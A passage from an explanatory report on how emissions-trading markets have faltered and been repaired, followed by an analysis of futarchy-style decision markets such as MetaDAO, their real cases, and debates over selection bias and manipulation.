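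The South Coast Air Quality Management District let each facility base its allocation on its peak year, so that a recession would not lock in low production. Companies left 37 percent of permits unused in the first year and 28 percent in the second. Permits were cheap, and many companies bought them each year instead of installing equipment. The district expected the surplus to run out after five or six years and warned companies, but the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) found in *An Evaluation of the South Coast Air Quality Management District* (2002) that most did not act in time.

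When California ran short of electricity in the summer of 2000, the permit surplus was nearly gone. Power stations in the region ran much more than usual and so needed more permits. The price of a nitrogen oxide permit rose from about $4,000 a ton in 1999 to more than $40,000. High prices are supposed to make companies install pollution controls, but getting approval and building the equipment takes far longer than a summer. The rules included a "backstop" price of $15,000 a ton, but exceeding it only obliged officials to propose changes, as the district's *Report on Potential Backstop Measures to Stabilize NOx RECLAIM Trading Credits Prices* (2001) explains. Emissions exceeded the cap in 2000 and 2001.

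In 2001 the district took the power stations out of the general market, ordered them to install controls and charged them $15,000 a ton for emissions they could not cover with permits. It also made other large facilities submit compliance plans, and in 2005 it decided to cut the number of nitrogen oxide permits by more than 20 percent by 2011.

Assessments differ widely. South Coast AQMD's *RECLAIM* (2007) credits the programme with cutting nitrogen oxides by 62 percent, or 43 tons a day, between 1994 and 2005. Moore's *RECLAIM* (2011) calls it a failed experiment and cites a reduction of only 16 percent, or 4,144 tons a year, as the programme neared the end of its first decade. Both figures can be right. Moore's is about 11 tons a day, so roughly three-quarters of the reduction by 2005 came later, when the power stations were under direct orders to install controls. The district concedes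 that it could largely have avoided the trouble at the power stations by keeping an older rule that required such controls by 2000.

Later markets have put firmer limits on the price. California's carbon market, which opened in 2013, has a minimum auction price, and since 2021 the state has also offered companies as many permits as they need at a set maximum price. It has not yet sold any this way because the market price has stayed far below that maximum. Such sales would let emissions exceed the cap, so the state is supposed to spend any proceeds on equivalent cuts elsewhere. IEMAC (2026), the committee that advises California on the market, treats the handling of this money as a question of environmental integrity. The EU has chosen a softer limit for its second carbon market, which will cover heating and road fuel from 2028, according to the European Commission's *Commission welcomes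 agreement on key safeguards for the new emissions trading system* (2026). If the price passes €45 in 2020 money, the reserve will release 40 million extra permits, double the earlier number, as The Brussels Times' *EU deal tightens carbon pricing rules to curb volatility in road transport* reports. The price can keep rising once companies have bought those permits.

### Tax fraud and stolen permits

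Between 2008 and 2010 criminals used the European market to steal value-added tax, a sales tax that each seller collects and passes to the government. A trader bought permits from another EU country, where the cross-border sale was free of the tax, resold them at home with 20 percent tax added, and vanished with the tax. The next buyer could export the permits, reclaim the tax from the government and start the cycle again. The same fraud had worked with mobile phones, but permits were easier because nobody had to ship anything. Europol, the EU's police agency, estimated that the fraud cost about €5 billion and made up as much as 90 percent of trading in some countries.

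Trading volume was therefore a very poor sign that the market was healthy. Governments ended most of the fraud by making the buyer, instead of the seller, account for the tax.

Hackers also stole permits. Each country ran its own electronic registry, some protected by little more than a password, and in January 2011 the Commission suspended transfers across the EU after thefts worth about €30 million. It later moved all accounts to a single registry, where a second person has to approve transfers and many transfers take effect only after a delay. Both crimes could have destroyed confidence in the permits, though neither raised the cap.

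### Credits for cuts outside the cap

An offset is a credit for a tonne that somebody outside the cap did not emit. A German power company could once pay for a wind farm in China and use the resulting credits in place of permits. If the developer would have built the wind farm anyway, each credit let the company emit an extra tonne without any matching cut elsewhere.

A meter can measure a factory's actual emissions, but a credit also depends on what the factory would have emitted without the payment, which can only be estimated. The seller profits from overstating that estimate, and the buyer needs only a valid certificate. Some factories that earned credits for destroying HFC-23, a potent greenhouse gas that is a by-product of making refrigerant, appear to have produced more of the gas so that they could destroy it.

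*How additional is the Clean Development Mechanism?* (Cames et al., 2016) examined the United Nations scheme that supplied most of Europe's credits and judged that 85 percent of its projects were unlikely to have delivered the cuts they claimed. *Systematic assessment of the achieved emission reductions of carbon crediting projects* (Probst et al., 2024) pooled studies of projects that had earned almost a billion tonnes of credits, about a fifth of all those issued worldwide. It estimated that less than 16 percent of the credits it covered represented real cuts. The share was 68 percent for projects that destroyed HFC-23, a gas factories had little other reason to destroy, and 11 percent for cleaner cooking stoves. The paper found no significant reduction from Chinese wind farms. The other four-fifths of credits may be better or worse, since researchers have not studied every kind of project.

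The EU no longer accepts offsets from companies. California accepts them but limits them to 4 percent of a company's obligation for 2021 to 2025 and 6 percent for 2026 to 2030, according to IETA (2025), a trade association. The EU's July 2026 proposal would bring foreign credits back indirectly. The EU would buy up to 260 million of them itself and issue more permits in return. If it could not find enough good-quality credits, the cap would be stricter.

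### Predicted and measured leakage

Companies can also meet a cap by moving production to places the cap does not cover. Economists express this leakage as a share of the cut. At a rate of 27 percent, cutting 100 tonnes of emissions inside the market adds 27 tonnes outside it. Chen, Di Gregorio and Paavola (2026), in *Carbon leakage in emissions trading systems*, compared studies that predict leakage with a model and studies that look for it after a cap takes effect.

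Predicted rates of carbon leakage from 25 studies range from −8 to 90 percent, with an average of 27. A negative rate means that emissions outside the market also fall, for instance because cleaner technology spreads. The predicted rate falls by almost 5 points for each additional 10 percentage points of world emissions under carbon markets, and by about 9 points with measures such as a carbon charge on imports. The type of model makes a larger difference, 17 points, so the average is a poor guide to any particular market.

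The measured evidence is thin, as the table shows.

| Where emissions might move | Studies pooled | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Traded goods | 3 | no significant change |
| Power stations in neighbouring US states | 4 | no significant change overall, a small rise in coal power |
| The same company's plants outside the market | 4 | no significant change on average, though Chinese companies did shift emissions |
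| New investment outside the market | 4 | a significant increase |

These results neither confirm nor refute the 27 percent figure. The investment studies count things like new subsidiaries rather than tonnes of emissions, and a new subsidiary abroad doesn't necessarily replace a factory at home. Most of the trade studies cover the first three phases of the European market, when vulnerable industries received generous free permits. Finding little leakage in that period is weak evidence about what would happen if those industries had to pay for their permits.

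The investment result is still worrying, because Chinese companies moved investment within about three years at an average carbon price of only $5 a tonne. The electricity studies are also relevant to the Regional Greenhouse Gas Initiative, a market in the northeastern United States that has the largest estimated emissions cut of any carbon price. Power companies there replaced some of their own generation with imports from gas-fired plants outside the market, so the net cut was probably smaller. But in Tokyo and neighbouring Saitama, companies under the cap also reduced emissions at their uncapped sites.

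### How the sulphur dioxide market ended

The American sulphur dioxide market had accurate monitors, heavy fines and almost complete compliance. By the early 2000s, however, health research had shown that a much lower cap would save many lives. Only Congress could change the cap, which was set by statute, and it did not. In 2005 the EPA instead used its power over pollution that drifts across state lines. Under its new rule, power companies in the eastern states would have had to surrender two permits for each ton they emitted from 2010. With permits expected to become scarce, the price reached about $1,600 a ton by the end of 2005.

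A federal appeals court struck the rule down in July 2008. The law required each state to stop its pollution from harming the states downwind, and the court held that trading across the whole region could not guarantee this. It also held that the EPA had no authority to reduce the value of permits that Congress had created. The court let the rule stand while the EPA wrote a replacement. The replacement, issued in 2011, set a limit for each state, restricted trade between states and required new permits. The old permits were useful only for meeting the national cap, and emissions were already far below it, so the permits sold for less than a dollar at the EPA's 2012 auction.

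Emissions kept falling because states and the EPA were now limiting them in other ways, but the country lost the cost savings from trading. Schmalensee and Stavins note the irony that the government that had pioneered permit trading then regulated it out of use.

### Who could change the rules

In most of these cases, recovery depended on a public body that could measure emissions, punish companies and change the rules. The EU had reliable emissions data by the end of its pilot phase, and its legislators could withdraw permits. The Los Angeles district had written into its rules that permits were not property, so it could cut their number without buying them back. The EPA could measure emissions and punish companies but could not lower the national cap, and its market did not recover. Regulators could not reliably measure the emissions cuts from offsets, and the EU gave up on repairing offsets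 and stopped accepting them.

The pattern is partly true by definition, since repairing a market means changing it. It is more useful to ask, before a market opens, who will be able to change the cap and how quickly. The EU took about six years after the 2013 surplus to get a reserve working, while the Los Angeles district changed its rules within a year of the price spike.

RECLAIM itself is an exception to the pattern if recovery means lasting success. The district had all three powers and used them, and by 2007 companies' annual compliance with their allocations was 96 to 98 percent. Its staff thought then that returning to ordinary regulation would be impractical, but the district has since decided to do so. A committee agenda lists both the market's 31st annual report and an update on moving its facilities to conventional rules (South Coast AQMD, 2026). Ontario's carbon market opened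 in 2017 and joined California's in January 2018. A newly elected provincial government cancelled it that July to keep a campaign promise, although the market had not broken down.

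## Decision markets that have governed real organisations

A decision market is meant to choose the policy itself, whereas a permit market only determines who cuts emissions after a legislature or regulator has decided how far they must fall. Robin Hanson proposed governing by decision markets in 2000, but hardly anyone tried it for more than twenty years. Since late 2023, several online organisations have used them to raise money, pay staff and, in one case, return a company's cash to its investors.

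### Hanson's proposal

Governments often adopt policies that hurt almost everyone, although some people understood the harm beforehand. In *Futarchy*, Hanson blames institutions that ignore those people. He would pay anyone who knows the current market price is wrong to correct it. He prefers this to putting experts in charge, because they might serve themselves and would soon stop being the relevant experts.

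Under futarchy, elected representatives define a measure of national welfare, which officials later calculate. It could start from GDP and add health, leisure, inequality and the environment. Traders then bet on that measure in two markets for each proposed policy. Bets in the first market count only if the policy becomes law, and bets in the second count only if it is rejected. Otherwise, traders get their stakes back. If a claim pays $1 for every point on the welfare index, and traders will pay $52 for it in the first market and $50 in the second, they expect the law to add two points. When the markets clearly favour a policy, it becomes law without a further vote.

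The argument depends on three premises: that bad policy comes largely from ignoring available knowledge, that people can tell afterwards whether a country is prosperous or miserable, and that speculative markets gather information better than other institutions do. To support the third, Hanson notes that racetrack odds beat racing experts, that orange juice futures improve on government weather forecasts, and that betting markets at Hewlett-Packard beat the company's official forecasts of printer sales. These markets each forecast a single outcome. A decision market has the harder task of estimating the difference a choice makes, and the success of these forecasts doesn't establish that it can do so.

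Hanson told the podcast Clearer Thinking that democracy combines people's values and gathers information, and that he would change only how it gathers information. *Shall we vote on values, but bet on beliefs?* (Hanson, 2013) works through thirty-three design issues that this change raises. One of its examples is a company, where the share price already provides a measure of success. The organisations that have adopted decision markets mostly use a version of this measure.

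### How MetaDAO reaches a decision

MetaDAO is a decentralised autonomous organisation (DAO) on the Solana blockchain that opened in November 2023. It makes its own decisions by market and runs markets for other DAOs. It measures success by the price of a governance token, which is META for its own decisions. Blockworks' *Understanding futarchy on Solana* describes the main steps.

1. Somebody files a proposal, together with the instructions that the software will carry out if it passes.
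2. Traders split their money. One dollar, held as a digital token called USDC, becomes one "pass" dollar and one "fail" dollar. One META splits in the same way.
3. Two markets run side by side, usually for three days. Traders exchange pass META for pass dollars in one and fail META for fail dollars in the other.
4. The software averages the price in each market over the trading period, so a burst of buying in the last minute has little effect.
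5. If the average pass price is higher than the average fail price by a set margin, typically 3 percent, the proposal passes.
6. Claims on the result that occurred turn back into ordinary dollars and tokens, and the other claims become worthless. This undoes every trade in the losing market.

Suppose META costs $10 and someone proposes spending $300,000 on new engineers. A trader who thinks the engineers will make META worth $11.50 splits $1,040 into 1,040 pass dollars and 1,040 fail dollars. Pass META costs 10.40 pass dollars, so the trader buys 100 pass META and keeps the fail dollars.

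| The trader holds | If the proposal passes | If it fails |
|---|---|---|
| 100 pass META | becomes 100 META | worthless |
| 1,040 fail dollars | worthless | becomes $1,040 |
| Overall | has paid $1,040 for 100 META | has the original $1,040 back |

The trader profits only if the proposal passes and META is then worth more than $10.40. If META reaches $11.50, the gain is $110, and if it drops to $9, the loss is $140. Someone who expects the hiring to waste money can do the reverse by splitting 100 META and selling the pass half for 1,040 pass dollars. That person ends with $1,040 if the proposal passes and the same 100 META if it fails.

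If pass META averages $10.50 and fail META averages $10, the gap is 5 percent and MetaDAO hires the engineers. If pass META averages only $10.20, the gap is 2 percent and the proposal fails, even though traders expect it to help. The margin guards against random price movements but also blocks small improvements. For the same reason, the method suits only large decisions. Blockworks gives the example of a DAO choosing a new mascot, which no trader would expect to move the price.

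### A rejected token sale

In October 2025 the small team behind MetaDAO proposed creating about 1.47 million new META tokens and selling them to two venture capital firms, DBA and Variant, for $6 million. The price of $4.08 per token was 30 to 40 percent below the market price while the proposal was being traded, and the sale would have diluted existing holders by 7 to 8 percent. Traders rejected the proposal on 13 October after about $879,000 of trading, according to The Defiant's *MetaDAO Community Votes Against VC Discount in $6M OTC Deal*. META then rose more than 16 percent, to $6.95. MetaDAO could afford to refuse the sale because it had $1.8 million in cash, enough for about two years.

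That October, traders also approved a different proposal, to sell up to 2 million META privately and disclose each sale within a day. Pine Analytics, in *MetaDAO Q4 2025 Quarterly Report*, puts the proceeds at $10 million. MetaDAO's disclosure filing, published by Blockworks as *MetaDAO*, shows that buyers including Variant received about 1.3 million tokens, which works out at roughly $7.70 per token. MetaDAO therefore raised two-thirds more money than it would have in the rejected deal and sold fewer tokens.

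This is the best result in MetaDAO's record, but the market was not solely responsible for it. META was rising partly because another project's token sale on the platform had gone very well. Holders might also have rejected a 30 percent discount for outsiders in an ordinary vote. DBA's co-founder later agreed that the discount had been too large, and thought that putting the exact terms of a private sale up for public trading had been a mistake. He suggested letting traders approve a price range and leaving the team to negotiate within it, much as company boards do.

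### The liquidation of Ranger Finance

Ranger Finance, a trading service on Solana, raised $8 million through MetaDAO in January 2026 by selling tokens at $0.80. Investors had offered $86 million. The token soon fell below the sale price, and within three days of the sale some holders proposed spending $2 million of the treasury to buy back tokens. According to SolanaFloor's *$RNGR Buyback Proposal Sparks Debate on Ownership Coins*, opponents called this "exit liquidity", meaning the company would pay disappointed speculators to leave.

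On 3 March a group of holders proposed closing the treasury altogether. They accused the team of presenting projections to investors as results. Ranger had claimed $5 billion in trading volume and $2 million in revenue, but Blockworks' *Kraken cracks the Fed* puts the actual figures at $2 billion and about $500,000. During trading, the pass price was about 7 percent above the fail price. The proposal passed after three days, and $5.04 million to be returned to holders came out of the treasury and the pool of funds that supported trading in the token.

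Supporters took this as proof that decision markets protect investors. In an ordinary token sale, buyers who discover that a team has misled them can usually do little except sell at a loss. Critics told SolanaFloor that uninformed and impatient traders had shut down a young company, and that other founders would now avoid MetaDAO. A founder of another project thought that MetaDAO had merely made founders, rather than investors, bear the risk of being robbed.

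The prices can't show whether the team had misled anyone. A token was worth a share of the cash if the proposal passed and a share of the business if it failed, so the 7 percent gap means traders preferred the cash. They might have preferred it just as much if the team had been honest and the business merely weak.

The team first said it would carry on with a narrower product. By mid-May it had given up, and co-founder Barrett Williams admitted that staff, contributors and suppliers would not receive everything they were owed. In SolanaFloor's *Ranger Finance Winds Down After Delayed Funding, Treasury Liquidation & Drift Exploit*, Williams blames a delay in the original fundraising, the liquidation, and a $285 million theft from Drift, a trading platform that Ranger relied on. Williams has an obvious interest in that account, and Ranger's collapse fits both readings of the vote. The traders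 may have seen early that the business was failing, or they may have helped to make it fail. On either reading, the money that staff did not receive is a cost of the decision, and a token price includes such costs only if the holders have to bear them.

### A buyout of token holders

In June 2026 traders approved a buyout at Zinc, another Solana project. Zinc had issued a newer token, and the owners of about 65 percent of the circulating supply of its old token, ZKFG, wanted to retire it. They offered every holder $0.15 per token. Zinc's operator would then receive the intellectual property and could wind up the old legal entity. Solana Compass (2026) gives closing prices of $0.1614 for a pass and $0.1545 for a fail, a gap of about 4.5 percent. Trading came to $647,450, more than the $450,000 to $585,000 the buyout was expected to pay out.

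The deal had taken three attempts. Traders had passed an earlier version that month, but nobody carried it out because it had no escrow account to guarantee the money, its terms on intellectual property were unclear and some of its software instructions were invalid. MetaDAO's software can move tokens that a DAO already holds, but it can't make a buyer pay, so the version that passed on 20 June took effect only if the buyers put their money in escrow within seven days.

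The closing prices are also odd, because a token redeemable for $0.15 shouldn't be worth $0.1614 unless traders expected something beyond the buyout, such as a share of leftover funds or a better offer if the escrow fell through. The group behind the proposal had a strong interest in the result and plenty of tokens to trade with. That doesn't show that it pushed the price up, but a gap of only 4.5 percent is weak evidence that the buyout was good for the other 35 percent.

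### Scale, trading and the override

According to Galaxy's *Conditional Markets Are Beginning to Blossom*, decision markets governed $50.5 million across 22 DAOs by October 2026, an average of $2.3 million each. Much of the information about MetaDAO comes from people with a stake in it. Galaxy is a digital-asset investment firm, and MetaDAO's filing lists it as a market maker, hired to trade META so that buyers and sellers can always find a price, with up to 600,000 META on loan. Hanson is a paid adviser to MetaDAO and was granted tokens equal to 0.1 percent of the supply at the time.

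Trading was very thin at first. Galaxy's *The State of Onchain Futarchy* (2025) counted 62 decisions in nine DAOs by early 2025. Traders had made 10,318 trades worth $2.26 million since May 2024, an average of $219 a trade and about $54,000 a decision. Pine Analytics reports only $205,000 of trading on proposals in the third quarter of 2025 and $3.6 million in the fourth. The rejected token sale appears to account for about a quarter of the fourth-quarter total. One of MetaDAO's founders told Blockworks that he hadn't foreseen how much trouble people would have learning the method.

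MetaDAO says that the market makes every decision and that no individual holds a privileged role. But the same Blockworks filing describes a committee of key-holders who can remove or cancel proposals and upgrade the software. Any three of its six members can use these powers (another passage says three of five). The company that develops MetaDAO directs the committee and has some of its own people on it. The filing presents these powers as a backstop for when a proposal can't otherwise be carried out, and MetaDAO plans to give them up eventually. The filing does not record whether the committee has ever stopped a proposal that traders had passed.

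An emergency power is sensible in software that holds other people's money, but it means that MetaDAO's decisions are binding only as long as three people choose not to cancel them. The company that holds this power receives up to $240,000 a month from MetaDAO under a contract that traders approved, so its income can depend on a proposal it can cancel.

### What the record lacks

MetaDAO's record shows that the mechanism can be run, but not that it decides better than an ordinary vote. A list of decisions that turned out well can't show this without a comparison, and neither can a rise in the token price after a vote, since the price would also have moved under another system. A DAO could test the difference by randomly assigning proposals to a market or a vote, or by running both every time and following up the cases where they disagreed. Several DAOs kept their usual votes alongside the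 markets, so some of the data needed may already exist.

*Futarchy in decentralized science* (2025) compared futarchy with token-holder voting on ten past proposals from VitaDAO, which funds research on ageing, but it involved no actual trading. The researchers, who are active in the same community and knew how each vote had gone, estimated the value of passing and of failing each proposal themselves. For passing, they used what had actually happened. For failing, they used a cautious guess at the status quo, which was often zero. On these estimates, the paper reports that futarchy would have reached the same decision as the token holders in all ten cases.

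The method makes it almost certain that futarchy will appear to agree with the vote. VitaDAO voted to fund a company called Fission Pharma, which was then created. The researchers scored the outcome as 1 if the proposal passed and 0 if it failed, and concluded that futarchy would have funded the company too. But only 51.6 percent of the real vote was in favour. Voters, who didn't know the outcome, were closely divided, and traders might have been as well. The paper acknowledges all this and describes its result as a sign of compatibility rather than a validation. Even a sound result would be a strange argument for switching, because a market that always agrees with the vote adds cost without changing any decisions.

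MetaDAO also has no goal besides the price of a token. In *Shall We Vote on Values, But Bet on Beliefs?*, Hanson proposes that voters choose the goal through their representatives, independent agencies measure it, and courts strike down improper changes to its definition. MetaDAO leaves this out, which is reasonable for a business whose owners want it to be worth more, and a price is hard to misreport. But nobody has yet tested whether people can agree on a number for the public good and measure it honestly once money depends on it, which is the part of futarchy that would matter most to a government.

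Optimism, a blockchain network, ran the closest thing to a test in 2025, when it used conditional markets to choose five of 23 grant applicants. The goal was to increase the value of customers' deposits in the applicants' services. The grants were real, but traders used play money and competed for prizes. Deposits are still a financial measure, and their value changes with the price of the deposited assets, but a DAO can at least define its own goal and use a market to forecast it.

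### Markets that only advised

Prediction markets inside companies, which forecast an outcome and leave the decision to managers, provide better evidence on accuracy. In the main study, *Corporate Prediction Markets* (2015), the economists Bo Cowgill and Eric Zitzewitz examined markets at Google, Ford and an unnamed materials company. Employees bet on questions such as weekly car sales. The conditions were poor, with few traders, small prizes and staff who might want to please their bosses. The markets still beat the companies' own expert forecasts, by as much as 25 percent in mean squared error, a measure that counts large misses heavily. That is equivalent to a typical error about 13 percent smaller. Google's traders were too optimistic about Google, but such biases shrank over time as experienced traders bet against them.

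These markets forecast well but did not become part of how companies are run, and Cowgill and Zitzewitz note that businesses have been slow to adopt them. Microsoft, the CIA and British intelligence analysts have also experimented with them, according to an essay in Asterisk (2026) whose author built Google's current internal market in 2020. The essay describes all of the trials as small and attributes the markets' limited adoption to a lack of demand. Metaculus, a forecasting website where the essay's author used to work, has published thousands of well-calibrated forecasts over more than ten years with very little effect on institutions. Decision-makers haven't taken up its conditional questions either, which have the form "if policy X happens, what will Y be?"

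Large public betting markets haven't changed this much. Polymarket and Kalshi now handle billions of dollars a month, but about 90 percent of Kalshi's volume is on sport. Useful questions can attract very little money. Kalshi's weekly questions about Covid in 2021 averaged $8,000 each, and the price on one implied a 3 percent chance of a surge in German cases a week before the Omicron variant caused one. The essay finds that markets with more trading are more accurate if they last at least 90 days, but there is no clear relationship for shorter ones. MetaDAO's markets last only three days, so more trading alone may not improve them.

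Political opposition can also stop an advisory market. In 2003 the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, was preparing the Policy Analysis Market, which Hanson had helped to design. Traders would have bet small sums on political stability, economic growth and military activity in the Middle East, including on how one event would affect another. Sample screens on the project's website mentioned an assassination and a missile attack. On 28 July two senators, Ron Wyden and Byron Dorgan, denounced the project as a betting parlour for terrorism. The Pentagon cancelled it the next day, before anyone had placed a bet.

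## Whether decision-market prices show the effect of a decision

MetaDAO treats the gap between a proposal's pass price and fail price as the effect of the proposal. Critics of futarchy dispute this because the pass price estimates what a token will be worth given that the proposal passes, and whatever leads a proposal to pass may also affect the token's value in other ways. To decide well, an organisation needs to know what passing the proposal would itself change. Statisticians write the quantity the price estimates as P(outcome | pass) and the quantity the organisation needs as P(outcome | do(pass)).

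The pseudonymous blogger Dynomight compares this with vitamin D. People with high vitamin D levels are only about 56 percent as likely to die in a given year as people with low levels, so a bet that a stranger will survive the year is worth more if it counts only when the stranger's level is high. But people with high levels are also richer, thinner and less likely to smoke, and randomised trials suggest that taking the vitamin reduces the risk of death only slightly, if at all.

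The gap between the prices can even have the opposite sign to the decision's effect. Hanson's *Decision Selection Bias*, named for this problem, illustrates it with a board deciding whether to fire a chief executive. Suppose a company is equally likely to be struggling or healthy, and the board knows which but traders don't.

| Company | Share value if the board fires the CEO | Share value if it keeps the CEO | What the board does |
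|---|---|---|---|
| Struggling | $60 | $40 | fires |
| Healthy | $90 | $100 | keeps |
| Average | $75 | $70 | |

As far as traders know, firing the CEO would raise the share price by $5 on average. But the board fires the CEO only if the company is struggling, so bets on firing stand only when shares are worth $60, and bets on keeping the CEO stand only when they are worth $100. Anyone who treats the difference between the two prices as the effect of firing will conclude that it costs shareholders $40 a share. Hanson designed his own example as a worst case and expects errors of this kind to be rare.

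The bias can arise even when everyone has the same information. *Prediction Markets are Confounded*, a 2015 essay, imagines an American election in which everyone agrees on seven equally likely futures. North Korea attacks in two of them, whoever is president. One candidate wins in three futures and the other in four, and each group includes one attack. The market therefore prices an attack at 33 percent under the first candidate and 25 percent under the second, although the choice makes no difference. The essay's main remedy is a binding promise that the market alone will choose the president, so that nothing else can link the choice to the outcome. MetaDAO also works this way, and Dynomight's best-known example is a criticism of this remedy.

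### The two coins

An organiser opens a market for each of two coins. At the close, the organiser flips the coin with the higher price, pays $1 a share if it lands heads, and refunds all bets on the other coin. Coin A has a 60 percent chance of landing heads on any flip. Coin B is a trick coin with a 59 percent chance of being made to always land heads and a 41 percent chance of being made to always land tails. A day before the close, the organiser reveals which way coin B lands.

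Until then A is the slightly better coin, yet traders should pay far more for B. Someone who buys a share in B for 90 cents gains 10 cents if B is the heads coin, because its price then rises and the organiser flips it. If B is the tails coin, its price collapses, the organiser flips A, and the buyer gets the 90 cents back. The buyer can't lose, so the price should climb almost to $1. Even if the organiser flips the wrong coin one time in ten, a share in B is still worth about 93 cents.

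Bolton Bailey ran this market with real traders on Manifold, a betting site that mostly uses play money. According to the site's newsletter, *Manifold becomes a battleground for a long-standing debate*, B soon rose to 90 percent. Another user opened derivative markets on both coins to try to correct the prices, but the gap remained.

Bailey's rules nevertheless lead to good decisions. The early price misleads only someone who acts on it early. By the close, everyone knows whether B is sure to land heads, so the organiser flips B if it is and A if it isn't, and gets heads about 84 percent of the time.

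Dynomight therefore proposed a version in which the market might close at any time. Each day the organiser draws a number from 1 to 30, closes the market at once if it is 1, and reveals whether coin B is the heads coin if it is 2. The market is then equally likely to close before or after the reveal. In 200 runs where B has the higher price until the reveal, the market would close first in about 100, and B would land heads in 59 of those. In the other 100, the organiser would flip B only in the 59 where it is the heads coin. B would land heads in 118 of 159 flips, so a share in B is worth about 74 cents before the reveal. This keeps B ahead of A, and the organiser flips the worse coin whenever the market closes early. Here the mistake lowers the chance of heads by only one percentage point, but by the same arithmetic B would stay ahead even if it had only a 45 percent chance of being the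 heads coin.

A commenter on Dynomight's essay pointed out that this bias has a limit. Refunds protect buyers only while their option is unlikely to be chosen, and once their own bids might get it chosen, they risk losing money. If B had less than about a 43 percent chance of being the heads coin, its price couldn't reliably stay above A's, because buyers would too often end up with the tails coin. The bias can therefore lift a mediocre option over a good one more easily than it can lift a terrible one.

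Changing the payouts doesn't solve the problem either. Dynomight proves that if the organiser refunds all bets below some price, no payout formula can make people always bid what they believe. Two traders who agree about every case in which their bets stand, but disagree about what would have happened in the cases where they get refunds, will bid the same amount even though they have different beliefs about the coin.

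### Hanson's reply

Hanson, in *Futarchy's Minor Flaw*, agrees that the prices in both coin cases are badly biased and that it would be a mistake to act on them naively. He argues that the bias arises only when traders set a price, new information arrives, and somebody then uses that information to decide. Organisations can avoid this by letting people who know what the decision-makers know trade in the market, and by announcing a decision just before making it, so that traders needn't worry about information that arrives later. If they don't know when they will want to decide, they can hold a market at each possible moment and include waiting as an option. With the coins, flipping A now would trade at 60 cents, flipping B now at 59, and waiting for the reveal at up to 84.

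This works for the coins because the organiser controls when the information comes out, but governments can't schedule news about a war or a recession. They could measure prices over a very short period, as Hanson also suggests, but that leaves traders little time to find and correct errors. Insiders who are allowed to trade may also choose not to.

The Manifold newsletter mostly agrees with Hanson. It calls the coin market artificial because traders rarely know the exact odds or when a decisive fact will come out. It compares the problem to gerrymandering, which is serious for republics but no reason to abandon them. It also describes a trial where Manifold's traders used a decision market to choose moves in rock-paper-scissors and beat their opponent 4–3. A player who picks moves at random wins such a match half the time, so the result is almost no evidence that decision markets choose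 well.

### Deciding at random

Random decisions remove the bias for the same reason that randomised trials do. Dynomight's *Prediction market does not imply causation* describes a version with a 20-sided die. On a roll of 1 to 19, the organisation refunds every bet and does what it likes, including following the prices. On a 20, the bets stand and a coin flip makes the decision. Traders care only about cases in which chance made the choice, so hidden information and late news can't affect which bets stand.

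Even if the prices are always right, the coin toss makes the organisation choose wrongly in one decision out of 40. That may be acceptable for small grants, but hardly anyone would want NATO to decide on a no-fly zone this way. To limit the harm, Hanson suggests instead randomly rejecting about 5 percent of only those proposals that the market has approved, since failing to make a good change usually does less harm than making a bad one. This helps most when a proposal is almost certain to pass, because nearly all rejections are then random. If a proposal has a 60 percent chance of approval, it has a 40 percent chance of an ordinary rejection and only a 3 percent chance of a random one, so the fail price still mainly reflects ordinary rejections.

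Randomness also gives traders less reason to correct a price. If trading lasts a month and a savings account pays 4 percent a year, a trader who ties up $100 loses about 33 cents in interest. If bets stand only one time in 20, the trader must expect to make almost $7 when the bet stands to cover that loss, so traders may leave smaller errors uncorrected.

Someone with an interest in the decision faces the opposite incentive. A contractor who bids up the price of its own project loses money only if the die shows 20 and the coin picks the project, which happens one time in 40. But it wins the contract whenever the organisation follows the inflated price. One suggested fix is to let honest traders use collateral that pays out only on a roll of 20. This collateral should cost about 5 cents per dollar, so they could oppose the contractor cheaply.

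### Whether futarchy is parasitic

According to an argument from January 2026, the bias can arise inside the market even if the market makes every decision and no official has secret information. One example is a proposal to spend half a billion dollars on a giant bronze bull in Times Square, which would do slightly more harm than good. If traders believe such a luxury gets approved only when the economy is strong, they will take approval as a sign that the economy is strong.

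Suppose national welfare will be 100 in good times and 50 in bad times, both are equally likely, and the bull lowers welfare by 2 points either way. If the market approves the bull in 80 percent of good times and 20 percent of bad ones, average welfare is 88 with approval and 60 without it. The prices therefore favour the bull, even though everyone knows it is harmful. A rescue package for a weak economy has the reverse problem. It can look harmful even if it would help, because approving it suggests that a crisis is coming. On this view futarchy is "parasitic", since traders profit from betting on the economy while the country pays for the bull.

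The argument's weak point is its assumed 80 percent. If prices at the moment of decision already include everything traders know about the economy, traders learn nothing new from approval, and the gap shrinks to the bull's true effect of minus 2. Defenders of the argument can answer that no single trader knows everything the final price will include, so approval would still be news to each of them when they bet. They can add that if approval looks certain, a wrong price for rejection may persist, because traders expect refunds on that side and gain little by correcting it. The size of the bias then depends on how much traders learn between betting and the decision, which nobody has measured. The argument is also weaker for a DAO than for a country, because a token's price depends partly on confidence. If a showy project makes buyers more confident, the higher price is a real effect of the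 project.

Ford provides the closest thing to field evidence. Its employees bet on how well customers would like possible car features, and bets stood only if the company later tested the feature in market research. Cowgill and Zitzewitz found that prices for the less favoured features were too high. Selection bias would cause this, since a decision to test a feature suggests that managers see promise in it, but ordinary optimism would have the same effect.

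Hanson and Dynomight agree that a conditional price can differ from the effect of a decision, as it does in both coin cases, and that randomising fixes this but has drawbacks. They disagree about how often the difference is large enough to matter when the market price alone determines the decision on a known date. Hanson thinks theory can only partly answer this question and hopes to run laboratory experiments.

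### Traders who push the price on purpose

In his talk *Conditional Markets*, Hanson listed selection bias, incentives to bias the price and thin trading as potential problems with decision markets. A contractor has an obvious reason to push a price, but other traders can have one too. *Carroll Mechanisms* (Brown and McCormick, 2026) summarises a 2010 proof by Abraham Othman and Tuomas Sandholm that in some decision markets, a fully informed trader who doesn't care which option wins can still profit by getting a worse one chosen.

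Suppose a company will fund whichever of two projects has the higher share price. The better project has an 80 percent chance of success and trades at 75 cents, while the worse one has a 60 percent chance and trades at 30. A trader who knows the true chances can earn more on the worse project, which is underpriced by 30 cents rather than 5, but only if the company funds it. So the trader sells the better project's shares until they fall to 55 cents and buys the worse project's shares until they reach 60. The company then funds the worse project and cancels the trader's sales of the better project's shares. The trader has bought shares worth 60 cents for an average of about 45. *Manipulation in Conditional Decision Markets* describes such manipulation as costless after the fact.

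The scheme works only if no other trader corrects the price before the market closes. If another informed trader buys shares in the better project and pushes its price back up, the company funds that project, and the manipulator has sold shares worth 80 cents for as little as 55.

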